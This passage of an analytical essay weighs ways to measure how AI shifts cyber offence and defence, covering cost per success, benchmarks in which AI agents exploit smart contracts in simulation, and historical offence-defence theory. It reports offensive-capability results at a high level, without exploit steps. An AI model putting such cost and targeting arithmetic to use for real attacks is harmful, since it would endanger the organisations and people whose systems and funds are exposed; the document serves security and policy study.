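| 95 | $200,000 | 0 | 20 |
| 600 | $20,000 | 0 | 2 |
| 300 | $1,000 | 0 | 0 |

If the cost per success falls from $1 million to $10,000, the number of capable actors rises from five to 700. Budgets stay the same, and the five richest actors still hold 89 per cent of the total, so an analyst who compared budgets would see no change.

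The effect of a price cut depends on how many actors have budgets between the old price and the new one. In this example, a fall from $1 million to $100,000 raises the number of capable actors from 5 to 100, but a fall from $20 million to $2 million adds none. This is a weakness of thresholds defined only as a multiple. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), the AI company Magic defined its threshold for cyber risk as a tenfold reduction in the cost of attacks. Such a reduction could be harmless or serious depending on the starting price.

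The boundary is also less sharp than the table suggests, because cost per success is an average and some actors will be lucky. If attempts are cheap and independent, an actor's chance of succeeding before its money runs out is approximately:

1 − e^(−budget ÷ cost per success)

where e is about 2.718. An actor whose budget equals the average cost has a 63 per cent chance. One with a fifth of the average cost, like the 95 groups when the price is $1 million, has an 18 per cent chance. If all 95 spent everything they had, about 17 of them would succeed. A high average cost therefore keeps small actors out reliably only if each attempt is expensive too.

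### Anthropic's smart-contract benchmark

Few tests measure both what an attack costs and what it earns, but tests on smart contracts can. Smart contracts are programs that hold and transfer money automatically on a blockchain, the shared public record behind a cryptocurrency. A flaw in one can let an attacker take the money directly, so researchers can put a dollar value on the result.

In late 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues used this property to build SCONE-bench, a benchmark of 405 contracts that real attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. They did the work for Anthropic's fellowship programme and MATS, a research training programme. An agent gets an hour to exploit each contract on a simulated copy of the blockchain, and succeeds if it ends with at least 0.1 more units of the blockchain's currency than it started with. The researchers never tested an exploit on a live blockchain.

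Ten models made up to eight attempts at each contract. Together they exploited 207 of the 405, or 51.1 per cent, and took $550.1 million in simulated funds. Some models might have read about the older incidents in their training data, so the researchers also reported results for contracts that attackers had exploited after that data ended. The models exploited 19 of these, about 56 per cent, and took at most $4.6 million. Two contracts accounted for 92 per cent of this money, which leaves an average of about $22,000 for the other 17.

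A success rate would not have shown some differences between models. It would count one success each for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on a contract from which GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million. Opus 4.5 took more because it looked for other places where the same flaw could be used.

These figures are for revenue. Profit was impossible to calculate because the researchers already knew that every contract had a flaw, whereas an attacker would have to pay to search sound contracts as well. They therefore ran GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. The agents found two new ones, worth $3,694 in simulation. The costs for GPT-5 were:

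- $3,476 to scan all 2,849 contracts once
- $1.22 per scan on average
- $1,738 per flawed contract found
- $109 average profit per exploit, after average revenue of $1,847

The $1.22 is the price of an attempt, and a success cost more than 1,400 times as much because nearly all the scans found nothing. The profit is also uncertain because it depends on only two flaws. If GPT-5 had found only the more valuable one, worth about $2,500, the search would have lost nearly $1,000.

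Xiao and colleagues regarded their costs as a rough upper bound, because an attacker could use better filters to avoid scanning contracts that aren't vulnerable. Their own simple filters had already reduced about 9.4 million contracts to 2,849, partly by requiring at least $1,000 in funds available for trading. The bound covers only the cost of using GPT-5. It excludes the labour of building and maintaining the harness, the cost of hiding stolen money, the risk of prison, and the starting capital an attacker may need. Each agent started with a million units of simulated currency, which a real attacker would have to own or borrow.

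A real attacker could also arrive too late to take the money. An independent security researcher rescued the funds exposed by one of the two flaws and returned them to their owners. A criminal found the other flaw four days after the agent did and took about $1,000. The simulation credited the agent with the full value in both cases.

Other tests suggest that results depend heavily on which contracts the researchers choose. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) gave five agents six hours on each of 22 real incidents, and none of the 110 attempts produced a profitable exploit. The best agent had scored 61.1 per cent on an earlier benchmark of selected tasks. SCONE-bench counted a contract as exploited if any of ten models succeeded in any of eight attempts, but these extra chances probably do not explain the whole difference. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* attributes the failures mainly to the complexity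 of the real systems, in which an attacker must understand how several contracts interact.

*CyberChainBench* (2026) tested newer models and again found profitable exploits. GPT-5.5 took $57.4 million in simulated funds across 200 cases. Spending more per case did not reliably improve results. DeepSeek V4 scored 36.6 per cent at $0.37 a case, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 20.2 per cent at $14.92. These results support measuring conversion rates, since an analyst who ranked these two models by spending alone would have wrongly put Gemini first.

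### Falling costs and the volume of attacks

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, has made the most direct case for reporting cost per success in cyber evaluations. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead*, published in December 2025, points out that a success rate of 1 per cent sounds reassuring until one learns that a success costs $50. It gives two results from a leading model on the company's own tests:

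| Task | Success rate | Cost per attempt | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a misused encryption scheme | 1.7% | $3.81 | $224 |
| Moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $965 |

Irregular argues that testers should treat such tasks as practically solved. Both costs are below $1,000, the budget that RAND assigned to its lowest class of attacker. By the formula above, an attacker with $224 would have a 63 per cent chance of solving the first task, and about $670 would raise that to 95 per cent. However, each task is only part of an intrusion, and Irregular acknowledges that live systems with active defences could change both the chance of success and its cost.

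A result of zero may mean that the model cannot do the task at all. Irregular wants testers to report how much they spent before giving up, since failure after spending $10,000 is much stronger evidence of a limit than failure after spending $2.

A second article by Irregular, *Offense at Scale*, considers how cheaper attacks could lead to more of them. It argues that most organisations rely on "attacker scarcity": few people can carry out a sophisticated intrusion, and those who can have better targets than a software company with 50 employees. If AI makes the difficult steps cheap, attackers can afford to pursue smaller companies and probe more of large companies' exposed systems. This can happen even if a human directs the attack and a model does only the work that once required a specialist.

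The same mechanism appears in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, which treats an attack as worthwhile when the expected return exceeds the cost. Suppose an attack on a small company costs $50,000 and yields $5,000 on average. A profit-seeking criminal would not attempt it. If the cost falls to $1,000, the company becomes a target even though its defences and assets have not changed. Many companies are poorly prepared for this. The paper cites British government figures showing that only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and only 40 per cent had adopted two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login.

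In the formal model in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), attacks also stop above a certain cost. A defender chooses its protection, and an attacker responds. When the attacker's cost of effort is 4 or more, in the model's own units, existing defences deter the attacker and the defender buys nothing extra. At a cost of 0.125, the defender does best to put all its extra spending into ending intrusions faster. These numbers depend on assumptions about both sides, so they do not show where real attackers would give up.

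There is much less evidence that lower costs have raised the volume of attacks than there is on costs themselves. *Offense at Scale* gives no figures for costs or attack volume. Irregular has a commercial interest in the argument, because it sells security testing and would probably sell more if customers expected more attacks. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) describes it as a lab that works closely with OpenAI, Anthropic and governments. AISI has endorsed cost per success as a useful metric, but in an article it co-wrote with Irregular.

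Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to estimate the effect on volume. Their formula was:

expected harm per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

A lower price could increase the first two terms. The researchers estimated all four for nine kinds of attack, with and without AI, and found that the AI of 2025 increased expected harm in seven of them. No single term accounted for most of the increase, and weak attackers did not consistently gain more than strong ones. An analyst tracking only the number of capable actors would therefore miss much of the change.

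These estimates were based on opinion because nobody had counted the attacks. Nine human experts assessed one of the nine scenarios, and language models simulating experts assessed the other eight. The human experts disagreed far more about the numbers of attackers and attempts than about the chance of success. Murray and colleagues advised against using their exact figures for decisions. Their co-author Omer Nevo works for Irregular, so the study is not fully independent of the company's argument.

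Cost per success is also unsuitable for some attackers, as Irregular accepts. It works best for attackers who can choose among many targets, retry after a failure and expect few consequences. A state that wants to enter one particular network, where a failure may alert the defender, will care more about each attempt's chance of success than about a few hundred dollars.

### The reply from total resources

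Proponents of counting total resources can reply that lower prices also help rich actors. In the invented example, the five richest actors could together afford 250 successes at $1 million each. At $10,000 each, they can afford 25,000, while the 695 newly capable actors can together afford only 3,100. The five richest account for 89 per cent of the affordable successes at the lower price, the same as their share of the money.

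Both sides are right about this example because they count different things. Rodriguez and colleagues separate "capability uplift", which lets more actors carry out sophisticated attacks, from "throughput uplift", which increases the speed and scale of attacks. A hospital worried about extortion by small criminal groups should care that 695 new groups can now afford an attack. A government that expects a rival state to attack much of its infrastructure should care more about the 25,000.

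Rich actors may also be able to buy successes that poorer ones cannot. Withers (2025), in *Tipping the Scales*, a report for CNAS, argued that advanced models increasingly perform better when they run for longer, so money converts more readily into results. Cyber tests offer some support for this. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that models got further through two simulated networks as their compute increased, with no plateau. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which covered separate tests, reported that about 8 per cent of the tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

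But even the larger budget in that second set, a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt, was small. An attempt with that limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Somebody with $1,000 could have paid for about 100 average attempts, so a state's far larger budget would have added little on any one of those tasks.

Total resources become a real limit when an actor must succeed against many targets:

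budget required = cost per success × number of targets

At $10,000 per success, an attack on 5,000 targets costs $50 million, which only the five richest actors in the example can afford. If the attack has a deadline, the number of available chips also limits it. If each success takes ten attempts of 100 million tokens, 5,000 successes in one day would need about 390,000 recent Nvidia chips at the speed estimated earlier. Spread over a year, they would need about 1,100. A criminal group can usually wait, but a state that wants to disable its enemy's infrastructure on the first day of a war cannot, so the number of chips it owns or can rent at short notice matters much more.

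Defenders' costs also multiply with the number of systems involved, and defenders often have less choice about how many to cover. Conventional security software costs little to run on one more machine, so an organisation can use it everywhere. Withers warned that advanced AI may be different because its running costs could grow with the number of systems it protects. If a thorough search for flaws costs $1,000 per program, a company with 2,000 programs needs $2 million to check them all, while an attacker can pick one and spend $1,000. Withers added that the size of this disadvantage depends on how much future security tools benefit from extra spending.

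## The case for judging one attacker, one defender and one objective

A company that has to search 2,000 programs for flaws and an attacker who needs a flaw in only one of them may pay the same price per search, but they have different tasks. Some analysts think this difference matters more than the price. They argue that an analyst can't use a chip total or a cost per success to measure the offence-defence balance without first specifying who is attacking whom, what the attacker wants and how much loss each side can tolerate.

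### Four things to specify

Glaser and Kaufmann's cost ratio already depends on such decisions. They assume that states choose their forces well, and they specify the cost of fighting, the attacker's goal, a war rather than a battle, and a particular pair of states. An analyst can turn each of these into a question about a cyber operation that uses AI.

The cost of fighting is what a state loses when it uses its forces, not what it paid for them. A state that accepts heavy losses may be able to attack with a smaller army than one that does not. In a cyber operation, this cost is what the attacker loses if the defender catches it. Suppose an attempt costs $1,000 in tokens and succeeds one time in ten. A success then takes ten attempts on average, nine of them failures, and costs $10,000 in tokens. If one failure in five exposes tools and servers that cost $200,000 to replace, the nine failures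 add an average of $360,000. An intelligence agency with such tools to protect would pay $370,000 for a success that costs a criminal group with disposable servers about $10,000.

The attacker's goal matters because seizing a border province takes fewer troops than conquering a country. Smythe's *Cult of the Cyber Offensive* divides cyber attackers' goals into espionage (copying information), disruption (interrupting a service) and degradation (damaging a system). Smythe argues that espionage and disruption are usually cheap and favour attackers, while degradation takes so much skill and money that it favours defenders. He cites a count of 272 cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016, of which only 40 did significant damage. But states may also hold back from attacks they could carry out. Valeriano (2017), in *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace*, puts more weight on states'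 restraint and the difficulty of coercing anyone through cyber operations than on the difficulty of attacking.

An attack should be judged by what the attacker has gained once the defender has responded, because an intruder can break into a network without getting what it came for. The United States and Israel, for example, designed the computer worm Stuxnet to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment. According to Smythe, it shut down 984 of the centrifuges that enrich uranium, or about 30 per cent of Iran's capacity. But the International Atomic Energy Agency believed that Iran made up the lost production by running its other centrifuges harder. Huntley and Shives, in *The Offense-Defense Balance in Cyberspace*, cite the strategist Colin Gray's comparison with Britain in the Second World War, which prepared to take damage from bombing and fight on. Most tests of AI in cyber security measure success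 at a single step, such as exploiting one program or recovering one string of text, rather than whether the attacker achieves its objective.

An analyst has to ask whose network is under attack and who defends it, because the same model with the same budget may get into a clinic that has no security staff but fail against a bank whose staff watch the network all night. Huntley and Shives would also specify the date, because they think the question of which side dominates has an answer only for a given context and period. AI models are improving so fast that this period may be a few months.

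### Value less cost

Slayton (2017), in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, added something that the cost ratio leaves out, which is how much each side wants to win. She defined the balance by comparing two quantities:

attacker's net benefit = value of a successful attack − cost of the attack

defender's net benefit = value of a successful defence − cost of the defence

Part of her reason was that writers on cyber conflict had been using one term for several things. In a later reply to a critic, *Author's Response to Article Review 83*, she listed three: the relative costs of attack and defence, what each side gains per unit of effort, and the advantage of moving first. Even writers who compare costs may compare different ones. Huntley and Shives quote Krepinevich, who asked which side would win with equal resources, and Libicki, who asked how much a defender must spend to offset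 one extra dollar of attack. A network could favour the defender by Krepinevich's test and the attacker by Libicki's if basic protection is cheap but each further improvement is expensive.

Slayton applied her definition to Stuxnet and reached these estimates:

- The attackers probably spent hundreds of millions of dollars.
- Iran probably spent only tens of millions on defence.
- Each side seems to have valued the outcome at around $10 billion a year, judging partly by the revenue that the United States and Iran gave up over Iran's nuclear programme.

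Smythe puts the American cost at $300 million over six years. If Iran spent $30 million, a figure within Slayton's range, the attackers paid ten times as much as the defender. Subtracting these costs from one year's value still leaves the attackers with a net benefit of $9.7 billion and Iran with $9.97 billion. Slayton concluded that leaders on either side were unlikely to have focused on costs. An analyst who looked only at costs would see a strong advantage for defence and might expect no attack.

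These figures are what each side stood to gain from complete success, which Stuxnet did not achieve. *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, Slayton's policy brief based on the article, estimates that Stuxnet delayed Iran's programme by less than three months and calls it relatively ineffective. Smythe gives a delay of one to two years. When the stakes are this high, even a weak result can justify an expensive attack. If a delay is worth a proportionate share of the yearly value, three months is worth $2.5 billion, more than eight times what Smythe says the operation cost.

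The same arithmetic indicates when using AI to cut costs would change an attacker's decision. If AI had cut the cost of Stuxnet from $300 million to $30 million, the attackers' net benefit would have risen by less than 3 per cent. By contrast, a criminal who could take $5,000 from a small company has a reason to attack only once the cost falls below that sum. Cost per success is therefore a poor guide to the behaviour of states with a great deal at stake, though it is a good one for attackers whose costs are close to their gains.

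More tokens might not have supplied the most expensive part of Stuxnet. Slayton's brief attributes most of both sides' costs to skilled labour, and the attackers' great expense to intelligence. The attackers had to know how Iranian engineers controlled the pressure in the centrifuges. Engineers often pass on such knowledge in person without writing it down, so spies had to collect it on the ground. AI can already do some of the other skilled work, such as writing exploits, but an attacker with much more computing power would still need someone who knew how the plant worked.

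Valeriano objected that Stuxnet was probably an outlier and that Slayton had not justified choosing it. Slayton replied that researchers often study unusual events because they are influential, and that Stuxnet had produced a physical effect through a computer network, which many states want to do. She also described her figures as retrospective estimates, accurate only to an order of magnitude. One case is enough to refute the claim that cyber attack always costs less than defence, but not to establish the usual ratio between the two costs, even for attacks on machinery.

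Including the value each side places on the objective also makes it harder to study the effects of technology. If Iran's leaders had lost interest in enrichment, Slayton's balance would have changed even if the computers, the worm and the engineers had stayed the same. An analyst who wants to isolate the effect of a new AI model has to hold each side's valuation constant while changing the costs and the chance of success.

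### Why AI has no single effect

Lohn (2025) also points to different goals in *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, a brief from CSET, a research centre on security and technology at Georgetown University. Lohn declined to say whether AI will favour cyber attackers or defenders, on the grounds that the two sides have too many goals, and too many ways of achieving them, for one answer to cover them all.

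*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), a longer companion study, sets out the method. It collects nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers, nine that it favours defenders, and 48 about what makes cyber conflict distinctive. It then considers how different degrees of AI progress would strengthen, weaken or alter each, and arrives at 44 expected effects.

Several of the effects in Lohn's brief help one kind of attacker and not another. AI systems may gather a lot of information in one place, which would help a thief. If organisations remove manual controls because AI runs the equipment, they will find it harder to keep working during an attack, which would help a saboteur. AI may hinder an attacker who relies on deceiving employees if it takes over those employees' work, though the AI may have weaknesses of its own. Lohn thinks defenders could gain more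 than attackers overall if AI reliably does the security work that now overwhelms them and they keep up with the faster discovery of flaws. They could then make use of their ability to slow an intruder down.

This survey collects arguments and does not measure the size of any of the 44 effects. The effects could also vary and still follow a general tendency. For example, AI could help attackers with most objectives and defenders with only a few, and the answer would still depend on the objective.

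### One set of contests, several results

The contests in *Cybersecurity AI* are a useful test of this view because the two sides had nearly the same means, so anyone comparing total resources would have rated them equal. Both sides used Claude Sonnet 4 in the same harness for 15 minutes. In each of 23 contests, the two teams received identical machines with security flaws, and each team ran one attacking and one defending agent.

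Besides the stricter rules that removed the defenders' lead, the researchers recorded several degrees of success for attackers. The teams that reached each level were:

| Side | What counts as success | Teams, out of 46 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Got into the other machine | 13 |
| Attack | Also captured a file that proves access to a user's account | 6 |
| Attack | Also captured a file that proves full control | 1 |
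| Defence | Repaired at least one flaw | 25 |
| Defence | Also kept the service fully available | 11 |
| Defence | Also kept every intruder out | 7 |

Choosing the easiest goal for attackers and the hardest for defenders gives 13 successful attacks against 7 successful defences. The opposite choice gives 1 against 25. Both choices are valid, depending on the attacker and defender. A thief who can read a customer database once inside needs only the first level of attack. For a hospital, a repair that takes patient records offline is not a success.

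In the published comparison, attackers were 4.3 percentage points ahead when defenders had to keep the service available, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 13.6 points behind to 22.3 points ahead. *Cybersecurity AI* describes the results under the stricter rules as near-parity, but 46 teams are too few to distinguish parity from a large advantage for either side. The time limit may also have held attackers back, since a full intrusion takes several steps. People sometimes had to redirect the agents. Some of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which develops the harness they tested.

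Each side's access was also specific to this contest. Defending agents had the password that gave full control of their own machine, while attacking agents had only their target's address. This resembles a company protecting a server it owns and understands more than one that has to wait for a supplier to repair the software it depends on.

### The value at which each side breaks even

Smart contracts make it possible to compare the two sides in dollars. In Xiao and colleagues' search, GPT-5 cost $1,738 for each flawed contract it found. Counting only model fees, an attacker breaks even if it can take an average of $1,738 from each flawed contract. A defender's break-even value depends on who the defender is and what it gains by finding the flaw first.

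The next table keeps the $1,738 and adds two invented figures, a repair cost of $5,000 and a reward of 10 per cent. It assumes that an attacker would otherwise have taken all the exposed money.

| Who searches | What the searcher gains from a flaw | Exposed value needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | All the exposed money | $1,738 |
| Owner who can repair the contract for nothing | Avoids losing all of it | $1,738 |
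| Owner who pays $5,000 for a repair | Avoids the loss, less the repair | $6,738 |
| Independent researcher who gets a 10 per cent reward | A tenth of the exposed money | $17,380 |

All four use the same model at the same cost per success. The attacker has no advantage over an owner who can make repairs for free, but it can profit from contracts worth a tenth of what the independent researcher needs to break even. If owners rely on independent researchers, only criminals can profit from finding flaws that expose between $1,738 and $17,380. A 50 per cent reward would lower the researcher's break-even value to $3,476 and close most of that gap without changing the technology.

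The owner needs more at stake to justify the search if an attack is uncertain. If there is only an even chance that somebody would exploit the flaw, an owner who can repair it for free needs $3,476 at stake. An attacker's break-even value also rises with any costs beyond model fees. An analyst can include these factors only after choosing a particular attacker and defender.

### Many answers and no ranking

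Judging each case separately takes a lot of work. Ten attackers, 20 defenders and five objectives make 1,000 cases, and considering three levels of acceptable loss for each makes 3,000. A new AI model could change the result of any of them. Even a complete set of assessments would not show which attacker was the most capable overall, because one might be best at stealing from banks and another at stopping power stations. A government that has to decide this year which countries may buy advanced chips can't wait for 3,000 assessments, and a rough national total may serve it better.

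Slayton would reply that a single verdict hides the differences that matter most. Breaking into an information system can be easy and cheap, while damaging machinery is difficult and expensive, so a single verdict on cyberspace will mislead anyone preparing for either. An overall ranking of attackers has a similar problem because it must weight each objective. An analyst who ranks countries by their chips has chosen those weights without stating them.

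Huntley and Shives think commanders planning an operation need to know the balance under specific conditions, while people who set national strategy should ask how cyber technology is shifting the advantage between attack and defence in states' military forces as a whole. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* also treats the direction of change as worth knowing, even if people disagree about which side is ahead today, because knowing it can help governments push the balance towards defence.

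Judging each combination of attacker, defender and objective separately still allows some overall rankings. If one attacker has more resources than another and needs no more of them per success against any relevant defender and for any relevant objective, it is at least as capable in every case, so the cases don't need to be weighed against each other. An overall ranking is impossible only when each attacker is more capable than the other in some cases. The lack of a ranking hardly matters to a hospital or a power company, because it has one network to protect and a short list of likely attackers.

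Even one of these narrow answers requires data, and Slayton and Valeriano disagreed about whether such data could exist. Valeriano thought that records of breaches, together with war games and cyber ranges, could provide probabilities of success. Slayton replied that many victims conceal breaches and that successful intruders rarely reveal their failed attempts, which also used resources. In 2015 she had asked an organiser of the US National Security Agency's Cyber Defense Exercise how many attempts a successful breach took. He said that the organisers did not count attempts, because recording each one would distract the participants, and that the exercise was too artificial to provide good data.

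AI agents have largely removed the organiser's first difficulty, because software can log every attempt and its cost without distracting anyone. His second objection still applies to simulated networks. A company can reduce this problem by letting agents attack a close copy of its own systems, but it will underestimate what an attack costs if the copy leaves out the staff who would respond to the alarm.

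## Whether different actors get equal capability from equal resources

Two companies could spend the same amount on having the same AI agents attack copies of their networks, and get the same list of flaws. If one company repairs the flaws within a week and the other takes a year, the first gets much better protection for the same money. An analyst who uses money or chips as a proxy for capability assumes that such differences are small or affect both sides alike. Political scientists have disputed this assumption for decades, mostly in arguments about armies.

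### The assumption that states choose well

Glaser and Kaufmann deliberately exclude these differences from their cost ratio by assuming that each state makes the best choices open to it. Bad doctrine (the methods an army trains its soldiers to use) and mistakes therefore count as a lack of skill and don't change the balance. Suppose a well-led attacker would need $3 billion of forces to defeat a defender who has spent $1 billion, while a badly led attacker would need $6 billion. The balance is 3 in both cases, and the analyst attributes the extra $3 billion to poor skill.

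This separation helps isolate the effect of a new technology. Lynn-Jones (2001), in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, imagined an experiment to do this. Each year the US Army would stage a battle at its training centre in California. The defending commander would get a fixed sum, and both commanders could buy any existing conventional weapon at current prices. The Army would repeat the battle, giving the attacker more money each time, until the attacker won, say, 70 or 90 per cent of the time. The sum the attacker needed would measure the balance for that year. A change from one year to the next would reflect technology, because the experiment holds most other things constant.

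Real opponents face different prices and have access to different suppliers. Glaser and Kaufmann concede that states may lack access to the same means of conversion, and that equal spending may not buy equal forces. One army may pay its soldiers twice as much as another, or may find nobody willing to sell it modern aircraft. An analyst who knows only the two budgets and the offence-defence balance will then misjudge the attacker's prospects, even if both states use what they have equally well. In defence of assuming equal access, Lynn-Jones notes that new technologies tend to spread fairly quickly and that major powers often copy one another.

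Other critics doubted that anyone could separate skill from the offence-defence balance. In *Taking Offense at Offense Defense Theory* (Davis, Finel and colleagues), three scholars published letters challenging the 1998 articles by Van Evera and by Glaser and Kaufmann. Lynn-Jones reports that two of them objected that Glaser and Kaufmann's definition mixed the balance with power and skill, and ignored how each side's actions affect the other's. For example, the best attack on a careful defender may differ from the best attack on a careless one, so an analyst who assumes that both sides choose well may describe a war that neither side would fight.

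### Armies that use their forces differently

Biddle (2001), in *Rebuilding the Foundations of Offense-Defense Theory*, made skill the main explanation of who wins. Lynn-Jones summarises the argument from Biddle's earlier conference papers. Since the late nineteenth century, weapons have been so lethal that an attack succeeds only if the attacker does several difficult things together:

- It concentrates a disproportionate force at the point of attack.
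- It conceals and disperses its troops.
- It fires on the defenders heavily enough to reduce their own rate of fire.
- It exploits any breakthrough quickly.

A defender can make the attacker's task easier by placing its forces in too thin a belt or by keeping no mobile reserve to block a breakthrough. Biddle calls such choices force employment, and argues that they matter more than technology or the size of the forces. If he is right, one army could easily defeat another that has the same number of tanks and soldiers.

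Biddle tested the theory on the Second Battle of the Somme, in March and April 1918. He also argued that the American-led coalition won the 1991 Gulf War so easily largely because its forces were much more skilled than Iraq's. Four other analysts published critiques of that explanation. A single war is a poor test of it, because the coalition had better technology as well as better training.

The American Interest's *What Is Power* (2009) cites Ivan Arreguín-Toft's study of 196 wars over two centuries as evidence that the standard material measures of power cannot reliably predict who will win. Strategy, intelligence, resolve, weather and disease can all give the weaker side a decisive advantage.

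This evidence may understate the importance of resources. If both sides could see from their resources who would win, the weaker side would often settle before the fighting began, so the wars that do take place would include unusually many whose outcome was hard to foresee. Resources also improve the odds of success substantially, especially in long wars of attrition, where each side has time to replace its losses and correct its mistakes. Similarly, resources matter more to a cyber attacker who can try thousands of times than to one who gets a single chance and so depends much more on skill.

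Lynn-Jones accepted that Biddle might have an important explanation of victory in modern battles, but thought it might not apply to guerrilla wars or to wars before the late nineteenth century. It is also unclear whether battlefield skill can explain why states form alliances or start arms races, which other versions of offence-defence theory try to explain. Lynn-Jones also suggested that analysts could include skill in the measure of a state's power, since the political theorist Kenneth Waltz had already listed competence among a state's capabilities. An analyst who wants to predict the outcome of one attack can count skill as part of power or separately, but not both.

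It may be impossible to know how well an army uses its forces until it has fought a war. Cyber operations are easier to rehearse. A tester can give two teams the same model, token budget and simulated network, and attribute much of the difference in their results to skill. But a government can test only teams that agree to take part, which rules out foreign intelligence services.

### Gross and net resources

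Beckley's *The Power of Nations* (2018) offers a different explanation of why resource counts mislead. Most measures of power are gross: they add up what a country has, such as its population or its gross domestic product (GDP). Beckley proposes measuring net resources instead, by subtracting a country's liabilities from its assets. A country has to feed its people, keep order and maintain its industry before it can use anything against a rival. He groups these burdens as welfare, security and production costs.

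The Opium Wars of the nineteenth century show how much actors can differ in the capability they get from their resources. China's GDP and defence budget were more than twice Britain's, and its army had 800,000 troops, but Britain sent 7,000 and won. China could not use many of its resources for the war because its economy was less productive and it faced heavier costs at home.

Beckley wanted to replace the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), an older index that measures only gross resources. *The Balance of Power and War* explains that CINC combines a country's share of the world total on six measures into a score between 0 and 1. The measures are military spending, military personnel, energy consumption, iron and steel production, total population and urban population. A country with a large, poor population scores well on several of these, although supporting that population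 uses up much of its income.

Few historical records allow anyone to subtract every cost, so Beckley used a proxy:

net resources ≈ GDP × GDP per person

The Strategy Bridge's *The Topography of Geopolitics* traces this formula to the economic historian Paul Bairoch, who thought a nation's strength depended on both its total and per-person GDP. A reviewer of Beckley's book on American power, writing in *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled* on ISSF, an online forum for security scholars, notes that Beckley also uses GDP per person as a proxy for military efficiency. The formula is therefore meant to capture both a country's surplus resources and how well it uses them.

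Because GDP per person is GDP divided by population, the formula equals GDP² ÷ population. If two countries have the same GDP but one has twice as many people, the more populous country gets half the score. The invented example below compares the formula with another net measure, surplus domestic product, which Anders, Fariss and Markowitz proposed in 2020. According to *The Balance of Power and War*, this measure subtracts from GDP the minimum spending needed to keep the population alive. The example assumes a minimum of $1,000 a person.

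| Measure | Country A | Country B | Which is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 1 billion | 100 million | A, 10 to 1 |
| GDP | $10 trillion | $5 trillion | A, 2 to 1 |
| GDP × GDP per person, with A set at 100 | 100 | 250 | B, 2.5 to 1 |
| GDP less subsistence | $9 trillion | $4.9 trillion | A, 1.8 to 1 |

The last two rows are both net measures, but a different country comes out stronger in each. An analyst who subtracts costs still has to choose which ones, and that choice can reverse the ranking.

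According to CounterPunch (2019), Beckley found that the side with greater net resources, his measure of power, won 70 per cent of disputes and nearly 80 per cent of wars over the past two centuries. That is considerably better than coin tosses, which would get about half right, but the side with fewer net resources still won or avoided defeat in three disputes out of ten. The measure should be compared with CINC on the same disputes, because the two often favour the same side, and any index will do well when one side is both larger and richer.

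Adding variables to an index does not necessarily improve it. The American Interest describes a RAND study for the US Army which found that formulas with many variables almost always ranked countries in the same order as a single variable, such as GDP or energy consumption. Beckley's formula has only two variables, but it can change the order because a country may rank high on one and low on the other. An index of AI power that added chips, data centres and electricity together could have the same problem as the formulas in the RAND study, because a country with a lot of one usually has a lot of the others. The share of chips that a government can use may be more informative.

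### An eightfold lead that nearly vanishes

A similar subtraction for AI starts with the chips that an actor owns or can rent. The actor can use some share of them for attack or defence, and gets a certain amount of capability from each. If these losses are proportional:

effective capability = total resources × usable share × efficiency

Efficiency here runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that an actor gets as much capability from its resources as the best possible user would. In a hypothetical example, a large country has 100 units of compute and a small one has 12.

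| Country | Total resources | Usable share | Efficiency | Effective capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 100 | 5% | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Small | 12 | 30% | 0.6 | 2.16 |

The large country has more than eight times the compute but only 16 per cent more effective capability. Most of the lead disappears because the small country can use six times as large a share of its compute. Its better efficiency accounts for only a factor of 1.2.

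A government may be able to use only a small share of its country's computing capacity if private companies own most of the chips and have already committed much of that capacity. It would have to buy the capacity, persuade the owners to help, or compel them with whatever legal powers it has. A government with closer control over its companies might be able to direct a larger share of its country's capacity, even if the total is smaller.

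That share can change much faster than the total. If the large country could use 30 per cent of its compute in an emergency, its effective capability would rise from 2.5 to 15, almost seven times the small country's. Total compute includes this reserve, so it may be the right measure for a long conflict. In a week-long crisis, the large country may not have time to use the reserve.

The example also shows how hard the calculation would be with real numbers. Suppose an analyst knows each country's usable share only to within a factor of two, so that the large country can use between 2.5 and 10 per cent and the small one between 15 and 60 per cent. The large country's effective capability could then be from less than a third to more than four and a half times the small country's. Published estimates of the American lead over China in compute range from 5 to 1 to 14 to 1, but they all put the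 United States ahead. Correcting a total for conversion losses gives a more relevant measure, but it may be too uncertain to show which country is ahead.

### Models that money cannot buy

Multiplying resources by an efficiency score does not work when an actor cannot get the model it needs, because more resources then cannot make up for low efficiency. Anthropic has withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general sale, and OpenAI has done the same with the full cyber features of GPT-6 Astra. A buyer the developer turns away has to use a weaker model, however much money it has. Owning chips does not help, because the developer keeps the model's parameters.

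How much an organisation loses by not having access to a restricted model depends on the task. Suppose the restricted model costs $1,000 per success at finding a certain kind of flaw, and the best model on general sale costs $10,000. With $100,000, an organisation with access can expect 100 successes, and one without access can expect ten. The second would need $1 million to match the first. If the model on general sale can never do the task, the second organisation can't match the first at any budget.

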